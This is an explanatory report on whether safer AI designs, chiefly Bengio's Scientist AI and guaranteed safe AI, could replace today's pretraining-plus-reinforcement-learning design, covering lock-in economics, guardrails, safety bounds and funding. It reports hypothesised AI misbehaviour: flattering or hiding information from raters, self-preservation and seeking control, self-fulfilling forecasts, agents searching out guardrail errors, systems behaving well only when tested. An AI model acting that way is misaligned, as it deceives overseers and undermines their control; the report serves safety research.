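# How a safer AI design could replace the dominant one

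## Today's dominant AI design, why it is hard to replace, and four ways it could be

Almost all of the most capable AI systems in use in 2026, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built in the same two stages. Developers first train a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules, to imitate human text. They then train it further with rewards so that it reasons through problems, carries out tasks and answers in ways that people approve of. In this report, "the incumbent design" means this two-stage process. Some researchers think the design is fundamentally dangerous and have proposed safer alternatives, which are other ways of building AI that they argue would remove a source of danger rather than just contain it. None of these alternatives yet competes with the leading systems.

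An alternative design could replace the dominant one in four ways. A law could require designs whose safety outsiders can verify. A serious incident could change what buyers and governments demand. Current methods could stop improving. Or an alternative could become good enough and cheap enough that developers choose it without being pushed. The obstacle to all four is how much money, skill and equipment the industry has already committed to the dominant design.

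### From imitation to reward

The first stage, pretraining, supplies the knowledge. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, processes the lists together and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | the tokens before it) over the whole body of text. The formula has no term for translation or programming, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the surprise that networks trained this way on enough text could handle a vast range of tasks.

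The second stage is reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and now a leading critic of how companies train them, distinguishes three kinds in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). In the first, the network writes out a private "chain of thought" before answering, and developers reward it for correct answers to problems they can check. This produces what looks like reasoning. The second, agentic training, rewards the system for completing tasks in the outside world by using software tools and dealing with people. This produces an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The third, alignment training, rewards whatever human raters approve of, or whatever a second AI system, trained to predict their judgments, scores highly.

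Bengio objects to the recipe first because people wrote the training text while pursuing goals of their own, so a network that imitates it reproduces patterns that carry those goals. Reinforcement learning then favours actions that lead to rewarded outcomes, and after training the system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Developers also leave part of what they reward unspecified. If the target is "whatever the raters like", a system can meet it by flattering the raters or hiding information from them as well as by behaving well. Finally, staying in operation and gaining control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so a system that searches well for ways to reach its goals will tend to find those steps too, though nobody asked for them. A larger model trained for longer searches better. Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested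 AI Predictor*, call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

Bengio presents these as hypotheses about causes, and he has a rival design to promote. LawZero, the nonprofit whose team he leads, announced that paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and offered it as the basis for a different kind of AI.

The companies that build the leading systems, by contrast, keep the recipe and try to make it safe with better alignment training, tests before release, monitoring, and guardrails. Guardrails are components that estimate the risk of a proposed output or action and block it if the risk is above a set threshold. A reasonable argument for this approach is that if reward can instil bad habits, it can also train them out, and that developers learn most about which methods work by trying them on existing systems. Much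 of the disagreement is about whether good behaviour learned in situations that raters can check carries over to situations they cannot check, in systems more capable than the raters. Nobody has settled that question, and a developer who thinks the recipe can be fixed has little reason to pay for a replacement.

### How a technology gets locked in

Even if the critics are right, developers might keep using the dominant design. Economists call this lock-in, when a technology keeps its lead because so much has been built around it, even if another would serve better. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Such a market can settle on a technology that is not the most efficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies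 do not easily displace.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces Arthur's numbers in *Path Dependence*. In the basic version of the model, half the adopters prefer technology A and half prefer B. An early adopter gets a payoff of 10 from their preferred technology and 8 from the other, and each payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already chosen that technology. Once either technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who prefer the other do better with the leader. Adopters arrive in random order, so the lead drifts up and down until it passes 20, and from then on everyone picks the leader. In the forerunner of the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur pointed out that an observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

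A second version, in which everybody faces the same payoffs, shows how the worse technology can win. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3. B is the better choice once more than thirty people use it, but each newcomer compares current payoffs and chooses A. If payoffs are constant within each block of ten, the first hundred adopters get a total of 1,450 from A and would have got 1,750 from B.

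The same table shows why timing matters in Arthur's account. Making B win from the start would require paying the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, about 90 in total, after which B matches A without a subsidy. If fifty people have already chosen A, the total cost is 260. A smaller subsidy that runs out before B catches up has no lasting effect.

In AI, the rising payoffs come partly from learning by doing. Each large training run teaches a developer how to make the next one cheaper or better, and theory about another design can't replace that experience. Trained staff are another source of rising payoffs. In the best-known example of lock-in, as Puffert tells it, typing schools taught the QWERTY keyboard, offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists who knew them, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had it. An engineer deciding which kind of AI to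 specialise in faces a similar choice. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) adds a newer mechanism. It argues that AI tools that speed up scientific research within an existing framework make the framework more productive, so researchers give up more by abandoning it. The passage gives no measurements to support this general argument, but the argument fits AI research at least as well as it fits drug discovery.

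Equipment can also decide which design wins. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the better idea. Neural networks at first lost out this way. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary parts, including backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's numbers, which different people had invented three times since 1963. But they lacked a processor that could do huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. The field's favoured programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited the rival approach of writing knowledge down as logical rules. In the 2000s, researchers discovered that graphics chips made for video games happened to do the multiplications well. A 2012 Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to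 teach a network to recognise cats; a year later, another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

Since then the advantage has reversed. Manufacturers now build chips around neural networks, which puts designs that depart from the usual kind at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised ones. When Hooker wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. It paid off only if its use lasted more than three years, so chip makers aimed at methods with proven customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips tuned for the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, at the expense of rivals such as text diffusion. The history is persuasive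 evidence that hardware can delay new ideas, but weaker evidence that the neglected ideas were any good. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily test how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

Investment in the dominant design is now far larger than anything in Hooker's essay. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported in July that spending had passed that amount. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are on track for more than $720 billion of capital spending in 2026, roughly three times the level of two years earlier and most of it for AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. With Oracle added, the five spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year before, according to company filings cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending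 as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. That was $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. ITHome's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, citing a Bloomberg count, reports that they also have more than $3 trillion in future commitments, with $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Some of that is unrelated to data centres, and some of the leases run for 30 years.

A firm that owns its equipment can sensibly keep using it as long as running it costs less than buying and running something new, though the money already spent is not in itself a reason to stay. How far this applies to AI depends on the alternative. Buildings, power supplies and graphics chips would serve any design that still relies on large neural networks, so the trillions spent tie the industry more to large-scale computing than to one way of training.

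### The case that bad lock-in is rare

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis objected that economists had made lock-in look far too easy. They agreed that history always has some effect, but said it often does no harm because the path taken was as good as any other. Sometimes people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time. Neither case shows a market failure, which would require that the market stayed off a path someone knew to be better, achievable, and worth more than the cost of moving to it. They called this third-degree path dependence and said that nobody had documented a convincing instance.

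They argue that in Arthur's second table, whoever owns technology B could profit by paying the early adopters, since the later gains are larger than the subsidy. Lock-in to A therefore requires that somebody knows B is better and yet fails to make money from it. They also cite Sony's Betamax video recorder, which had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years but lost that lead to VHS, whose larger cassette held more tape, an advantage customers could see. VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. By 1984 every manufacturer but Sony had switched to VHS.

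Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor for new products in untested markets, where it matters most. Lock-in can happen before anyone knows the payoffs, and the result may be inferior even though nobody could have profited by preventing it. The critics have a point about QWERTY, because the ergonomic studies they cite found that the rival Dvorak keyboard had an advantage of two to six percent at most, which is hardly enough to justify retraining.

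The objection holds for AI in one respect, because nobody yet knows whether a safer alternative would match the dominant design at full scale. If staying with the dominant design is a mistake, nobody can demonstrate it today. Research and trials would change that. Arthur suggested in 1983 that governments might pay to explore promising but unpopular paths, though he warned that exploring many unknown ones is expensive.

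The other half of the objection fits AI less well. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the people who would gain from a better path to pay for it. For example, a family that wanted to record a whole film could buy a VHS machine. But the gain from a safer AI design would go largely to people who are not the developer's customers and have no way to pay the developer for it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their finding to private markets and added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". If an alternative gives developers a better product, then by their argument investors will back it and it will overtake the incumbent. If its benefits go mainly to the public, developers may keep the current design even without lock-in, because switching is not profitable for them. In that case a research subsidy would not be enough, and developers would also need to bear a cost for the harm they risk.

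### When a developer would switch

A simple rule brings these considerations together. It is this report's own simplification and comes from none of the works above. A developer switches when

(V_A − V_I) + (P_I − P_A) > S

V_A is the alternative design's value to the developer, and V_I is the incumbent design's value. P_A and P_I are the penalties the developer expects under each design, counting legal sanctions, liability for damage and lost sales. S is the switching cost, the one-off expense of retraining, new tools, new staff and lost time. All five are totals over the same planning period, in the same units.

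In an example with V_I = 100, V_A = 80 and S = 15, the alternative is worth 20 less than the incumbent and costs 15 to adopt, so switching is worthwhile only if the incumbent's expected penalty exceeds the alternative's by more than 35. If there are no penalties, but the incumbent stalls while the alternative gains 10 a year, the alternative catches up after two years and switching becomes worthwhile after three and a half. If both gain 10 a year instead, the difference stays at 20 and switching never becomes worthwhile, however good the alternative gets. Causes can also combine. If the incumbent stalls and its expected penalty is 15 higher than the alternative's, switching becomes worthwhile after two years rather than three and a half.

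| Route | What it changes | What would blunt it |
|---|---|---|
| A law that requires verifiable designs | Raises P_I, through fines or exclusion from the market | No alternative can pass the test either, so P_A rises too |
| A serious incident | Raises P_I, through lawsuits and lost customers | Buyers come to distrust all AI, or forget before an alternative is ready |
| A stall in current methods | Stops V_I from growing | The alternative relies on the same methods and stalls with them |
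| A competitive alternative | Raises V_A; shared tools also lower S | The incumbent improves just as fast |

A law can also affect S. If it gives developers several years to change, they can switch as their equipment wears out and write off less of it.

The rule omits at least two important things. It treats V_A as known, when uncertainty about it may be the main reason to wait. It also considers one developer alone, whereas in Arthur's model the value of a technology depends on how many others have adopted it. The tenth developer to switch could hire experienced staff and use tools that others had already debugged, but the first could not. A law that binds all developers at once avoids this problem, while a penalty on one company does not.

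### Displacement and absorption

A developer under pressure can also respond without switching designs. In displacement, most new systems at the leading edge use the alternative, and the incumbent declines. For example, programs built on logical rules dominated AI from the 1960s to the mid-1980s and later gave way to neural networks, which by 2015 had also overtaken older statistical methods in tasks such as machine translation. In absorption, the incumbent incorporates parts of the alternative and stays dominant.

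Absorption can be more attractive to a developer than switching. Suppose the expected penalty is 45 for the incumbent and 5 for the alternative. The gap of 40 exceeds 35, so the developer should switch. But suppose it can instead borrow a safety component from the alternative, which lowers V_I from 100 to 97 and cuts the incumbent's expected penalty to 25. The left side of the rule is now −17 + 20 = 3, which is less than 15, so the developer stays with the incumbent. Whether the public is safer depends on whether the borrowed component reduces the danger or only the penalty, and a regulator may find it hard to tell which.

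The switching cost, S, also depends on how much of the current technology an alternative would replace. Guaranteed safe AI, which requires mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, would need methods and skills that most AI developers do not have, so S would be high. Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal for a predictor without goals of its own, mainly changes the training objective: the network learns to model what is true instead of what a person would say or approve of. In a summary of an interview with Bengio, Robert Wiblin reports the claim that developers could keep almost all their current techniques and data, and that the new version need not cost more. This is Bengio's own estimate, and no one has tested it on a system as large as the leading ones. If it holds, S is small and most existing data centres would remain useful. Replacing the objective would still count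 as displacement, because Bengio thinks the danger comes from the objective. But a low S would also make it easier for developers to borrow the design without switching to it. A developer could train such a predictor on the chips it already owns, use it only to vet the actions of an ordinary agent, and keep selling the agent.

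## Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals

Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed a detailed design for such a predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), when the leading companies were turning to agents that can plan and act across almost any task. The paper's abstract, on LawZero's *Research* page, attributes the dangers of such agents, from misuse to an irreversible loss of human control, to the way companies train them. Another overview on the same page divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few means to act and no goals of its own.

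In July 2026 Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues turned the idea into a formal safety argument based on the distinction between predicting and acting. A climate model can forecast a flood without having any goal about whether the town builds a wall, whereas an agent with the goal of getting the wall built might exaggerate the forecast. A good predictor must be able to model liars and schemers, but on this view it can do so without lying or scheming itself.

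Bengio used to present Scientist AI mainly as a safe source of answers. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he conceded that he could have explained it better, because the longer-term plan is to build agents from the same predictor. The published safety argument covers only the predictor, not these agents.

### One question, from training data to answer

Suppose a depositor asks the system whether a certain bank will fail within a month. The bank and its numbers are illustrative, but the steps are the ones Bengio and colleagues describe.

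The work begins with preparing the text before training. A newspaper has quoted the bank's chief executive as saying that the bank is sound. Today's language models train on that sentence as it stands and learn to produce others like it. The Scientist AI pipeline would instead record that the chief executive said the bank is sound, along with the date and the newspaper. Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act. It commits the system only to the fact that somebody said something. A different syntax marks the few things the system may take as given, such as direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. Yesterday's closing share price would probably qualify, but the bank's annual accounts would not, since they are claims by the bank and its auditors. This sorting is called contextualization, and if a source's status is unclear, the pipeline treats it as a claim.

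The predictor is a neural network trained on these records. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. It is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting with a broad initial belief and updating it on all the evidence. This posterior is P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where D_n is the dataset of n records and P_0 is the initial belief, spread over possible causal explanations of the world with a preference for short ones. No computer could calculate the posterior exactly for every question, but more computing power should make the network's approximation more accurate.

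Suppose the predictor puts a bank's chance of failure at 5% before it considers the chief executive's claim that the bank is sound. When a reporter asks, the heads of sound banks call them sound 99% of the time, and the heads of failing banks do so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure becomes 0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99), or 4.6%. A system that approximates the posterior well will therefore give the reassurance almost no weight.

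Scientist AI differs less sharply from existing models than Bengio sometimes suggests. When he suggested that existing models' answers would come to describe the Earth as flat if enough people wrote that it was, the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, pointed out that their answers mostly contradict conspiracy theories. Bengio accepted this and pointed instead to errors and prejudices that most people share, which current models do tend to reproduce.

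For harder questions, a second trained model, the explainer, proposes statements that nobody has observed but that might bear on the answer. For example, it might propose that the bank's losses on property loans exceed its capital. The predictor then assigns probabilities. Suppose it gives that statement a 10% chance of being true, and puts the risk of failure at 40% if it is true and 1% if it is false. The combined answer is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 4.9%. In practice the system would average over several sets of such statements, and the user could read them alongside the number, like the steps of a proof.

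During training, whenever the explainer accounts for somebody's claim, it must also include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. To explain the chief executive's words, the predictor therefore has to estimate the probability that the bank really is sound, even if no record settles the matter. This is supposed to make the factual syntax, which appears in the data mostly in mathematics, computing and the sciences, usable for questions about banks or politics.

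Whether it will carry over is an open question. Wiblin could imagine it working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that failure would show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is how an honest system ought to fail. A confident misreading would be worse, and Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computing power will prevent it. They suggest ways to test that assumption, such as checking that the predictor gives matching answers to paraphrases and translations of the same question.

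Before the answer reaches the depositor, it passes through the scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the predictor and decides what to release. A forecast about a bank can cause the outcome it predicts. If the system publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and 5% is right, but if it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and 99% is right too. Bengio and colleagues therefore have the scaffold query the predictor about what would happen if the system released a particular number, and choose among the self-consistent answers by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest probability of harm.

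The last check is the guardrail, in which the same predictor estimates the probability of harm. Designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, since Bengio thinks nobody can write a mathematical formula for harm to people. In this example, H is a panic that spreads to other banks. The guardrail compares the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, if the system gives its answer and if it gives none. Suppose the probability of H is 1% with no answer, 1.2% if the system answers 5%, and 30% if it answers 99%. Answering 5% then raises the log-odds by 0.18, and answering 99% raises them by 3.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the system gives the depositor the answer 5%, but it would have withheld the answer 99%.

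Withholding an answer is not always safe, though. If the system answers questions about every bank but one, that bank's customers may infer that it is in trouble. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and leave the exceptions for separate analysis.

### Training that ignores consequences

So far this is a careful forecaster. The claim that it has no goals depends on how developers train it.

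Researchers have long considered "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions. Bengio thinks they wrongly assumed that developers would reward it for predictions that came true. The bank example shows why that is dangerous. A common way to score a forecast is to give it a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to what then happened. If the system publishes 5% and the true chance is then 5%, its expected penalty is 0.20. If it publishes 99% and sets off the run, its expected penalty is 0.06. Rewarding accuracy after the fact would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank. For the same reason, a more capable system might mislead people into giving it more computing power, or act to make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

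Scientist AI trains only on a fixed set of past records. Developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select versions of the predictor based on the effects of its answers. This rules out keeping whichever version made the best forecasts after release. Developers may retrain the predictor on a new dataset that includes later events, but only as further observations to explain. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, as the guardrail requires.

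A company might find the rule hard to keep. If it retrained the model every month and kept the versions customers liked best, it would again be selecting for consequences, even if each training run followed the rule.

The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its counterpart with the two futures' labels swapped alike, so it can't favor either future. In one example from the safety case, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast shifts the odds somewhat. Since up and down are interchangeable, a predictor with this symmetry that pulls the number towards +5 on one side of zero must pull it equally hard towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from every position, though it could still steer it to 0, because swapping up and down leaves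 0 where it is.

The protection is therefore limited by how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They admit that the property is hard to verify from a system's answers. An outside inspector would probably need access to the training code and records.

### The safety bound

Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even without a reward for causing harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The harms they consider require many wrong answers that fit together, such as a long series of false assurances that an agent's actions are safe.

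They sort predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures distance from the Bayesian target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

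The proof bounds the dangerous share within each band. That share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over all the bands therefore cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a million, the bound is only one in a thousand, so a lab that ran a thousand independent training runs could expect up to one dangerous predictor. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. Nobody has measured either number, and Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute them directly in practice.

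Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because coordinated mistakes are rare. Suppose a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. But neural networks' mistakes are often correlated. A network that underrates the harm of slow, flattering persuasion might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, so the share could be nearer to 1% than to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence only for illustration, and that their sparsity estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises. This seems the weakest point of the argument, because developers are unlikely to notice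 a blind spot that barely affects the loss.

They expect C_bad to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. A link could still arise by accident if something that helps a network fit the data also makes it underrate a particular harm. Researchers could look for such links, or search for dangerous predictors among networks with nearly equal loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling is also difficult because random networks almost never have the low loss of a well-trained one.

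The system's answers can add up to an unacceptable risk even if each is acceptable on its own. If the system gave thirty answers like the one about the bank, each raising the log-odds of H by 0.18, and the effects added up, the probability of H would go from 1% to about 70% without any answer reaching the threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that whoever deploys the system must also check the total risk, perhaps by giving the system a risk budget that each answer uses up.

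The argument also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, agents built on top of it, interactions between several predictors, or ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Nor does it show that the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. It specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it. The theorem is useful mainly for identifying what researchers would have to establish, and a regulator could not treat it as evidence that a particular system is safe.

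### From small models to company money

Scientist AI would keep most of the dominant design's techniques and data, so Bengio expects it to benefit from companies' improvements to their networks, such as better memory. But the guarantee requires training from scratch, so a developer could reuse its data centres but not its trained models. A network that has already learned to imitate people may keep the behaviour that the new objective is meant to avoid.

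LawZero plans to build up the evidence in stages. One set of experiments would train models of under 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, from scratch. These models would be far too small to compete with leading systems, but researchers could compare each one with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. Another set would take a larger existing model, preferably one that has not yet had reinforcement learning, and continue its training with the new objective. This is much cheaper and produces a more capable system, but it loses the guarantee. Bengio hopes to show that deception falls steadily during this extra training, without a loss of ability. Then he would ask companies or governments for the billions that a full-scale model would cost.

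In early work on Scientist AI, LawZero found that most openly available models lose points on standard tests after a little extra training of any kind. Bengio suspects the models' developers trained them too closely to the tests. If so, a drop in Scientist AI's scores would not by itself show that making a model honest reduces its ability, though a critic could fairly object that the same explanation could be used to excuse a real loss of ability.

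Published evidence on the central claim is hard to find. LawZero's *Research* page lists no test of a trained Scientist AI predictor, though it does list an experiment in which existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters detected disturbances to their own internal activity. The page may be out of date, since it omits the July safety case, but in mid-September LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development.

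The first product would be a guardrail for other companies' agents. Wiblin estimated that this would double the computing required, because a developer would have to train a predictor as capable as the agent, and Bengio called that roughly right. Elsewhere in the interview, Bengio said that a guardrail might need less computing because it specialises in harm. That is hard to reconcile with his view at LawZero's launch that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, which TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* relayed from The Guardian. Running the guardrail would also take more computing, because each check compares two estimates of harm, and each estimate may require averaging over several explanations.

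LawZero began with little money. TRT World reported initial funding of $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports a later grant from the Gates Foundation. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that philanthropists had given about US$35 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts funding at the June 2025 launch at $40 million, which fits the other figures if it means Canadian dollars.

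Governments have since become much larger backers. In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries would provide up to C$300 million for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing equipment in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the whole sum as secured, but LawZero's announcement says "up to".

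C$300 million would cover less than three hours of capital spending by the five largest technology companies at their latest quarterly rate, even if it were in US dollars. Bengio considers hundreds of millions enough for a proof of concept. The source of the money may matter more than the amount, because a government can fund a public benefit that a developer's customers would not pay for. The ministers had a motive besides safety, since both spoke of technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers.

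It is less clear who would then pay for a full-scale system. Wiblin doubted that a leading company would move a fifth of its staff to an unproven method, but thought a company falling behind with the current method might have more reason to gamble. Bengio found this plausible but would prefer a coalition of governments. He also thinks a working example would help regulators, who hesitate to impose safety rules that might give another country an advantage. If he is right, a proof of concept could make it possible to replace the current design through regulation, even if no company adopted the new one voluntarily.

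### Whether a predictor can compete with agents

An agent can run an experiment, see what happens and adjust, while a pure predictor has to work with the evidence it has. Safety researchers have long worried that this would make pure predictors, or oracles, less capable than agents. Wiblin added that a year or two earlier, language models had a great deal of knowledge but struggled to navigate a web page, and developers had to train them much more to turn that knowledge into useful action.

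Bengio replies that making the best prediction is separate from choosing which evidence to collect. A good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and the scaffold or a human scientist can then choose the experiment. Scientist AI could also learn practical skills without acting itself, from records of what other agents did and what followed. Bengio also expects it to be more capable than the dominant design given the same data and computing power. His reasons are that it learns causes, which stay the same when circumstances change, and that it must break its reasoning into statements that support one another.

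The formal argument offers limited support. Bengio and colleagues show how one could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions from a good enough Scientist AI predictor, so the new objective need not lose information. They have not tested whether existing training methods can produce such a predictor. When Wiblin asked why companies were not already pursuing the approach if it was better, Bengio said that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing systems. The mathematics is now public, so the first explanation will become weaker if companies continue to show no interest.

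The disadvantage is likely to vary with the task. It should be smaller in mathematics and programming, which supply checkable facts and where Scientist AI could learn from the same problems that companies now use to train reasoning. Long tasks in a changing environment are harder, because the incumbent's developers can reward an agent for finishing them and Scientist AI's developers may not. Caution also makes a system less valuable to customers, who pay for answers, if it often withholds them. Bengio expects the first buyers to be in areas such as banking and the military, where one reckless action can do more harm than many refusals. Those customers might sustain the design while it improves, but they would not make it dominant.

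### Agents by another route

A program can easily turn a predictor into an agent by querying it for the probability that each of a thousand possible actions will achieve a goal, carrying out the most promising one, and repeating. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may then be agentic even though the predictor is not. They hope to benefit from having the goals in program code that people can read and audit.

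A search for effective actions can also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that proposes 100,000 harmful actions would get about ten approved, and it could get many more approved if it had learned from earlier rejections. Bengio calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes using one network both to choose actions and to judge harm, and training it so that the choice of actions never exploits questions on which the judgment is uncertain. He says the same kind of mathematics will cover this version, but the published proof does not. Developers would also be tempted to improve such an agent by rewarding it for results, which would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove. Anyone who controlled the system could also delete the guardrail.

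Much of the plan's value therefore depends on an agent that Bengio says may take "more years than months". He wants LawZero to have something useful to offer at every stage, starting with a rough guardrail that does not meet all the conditions of the proof. Wiblin argued for working on existing systems instead. If simple repairs could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would reduce it by four times as much as a perfect design that took it from 10% to zero. Bengio responded that the world can afford both, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high. That is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it would not make the replacement arrive sooner.

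Using Scientist AI as a guardrail could even delay the replacement of the dominant design. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, has called Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring the most advanced systems, but a company that bought such a monitor could reassure its customers without giving up its agent. Bengio replies that companies are far more likely to accept an add-on than a new way of building AI, and that the add-on would allow more time to develop the full design. It might also be a better judge than what companies use now. Wiblin said that Anthropic had chosen its model Mythos to monitor Mythos, which is an odd choice if Mythos itself might not be trustworthy.

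Working with the guardrail would also give engineers tools and skills for building the rest of Scientist AI, which would lower the switching cost. In the earlier example of absorption, switching had an advantage of only 3 once the component had been borrowed, against a switching cost of 15. The developer would therefore keep its agent unless experience with the guardrail brought that cost below 3.

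## Guaranteed safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Scientist AI's guardrail estimates how likely an action is to cause harm. Guaranteed safe AI, a related family of proposals, would instead require a mathematical guarantee. A system could act only after a separate program had confirmed that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that this could work. Its first director hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only this way. By May 2026 ARIA had largely given up on that goal and was building tools for the makers of today's AI to use.

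### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Bengio, set out the common framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They start from the weakness of testing, which can reveal dangers but cannot rule them out. Although testers had examined ChatGPT for months, users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

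The proposed alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that determines whether the system meets the specification. If π is the rule by which the system chooses actions and m is the world model, then ψ(π, m) is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm when the system follows π in m. The verifier calculates that number or a bound on it, and the system passes if the result is in the permitted range.

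The verifier can be much simpler than the system it checks, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. An AI that nobody understands or trusts could therefore search for the proof, and people would only have to trust the verifier.

"Guaranteed" covers methods of widely varying strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. These give either a firm upper limit on the probability of failure or a known measure of how much the verifier has yet to check. Their definition also includes weaker methods that would reach the right answer only if they ran forever.

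### A battery on a small grid

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses electricity grids as its main illustration. Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. Operators cannot tell exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants running as a precaution. If operators could trust an AI controller, it could make better use of batteries.

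The following example reduces a grid to one equation and uses invented numbers, apart from the safe range. *Smart Grid Security* (2024) treats frequencies outside 58 to 62 Hz as a danger to customers' equipment. Let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and its normal 60 Hz. Every ten seconds,

next x = 0.9x + u + w

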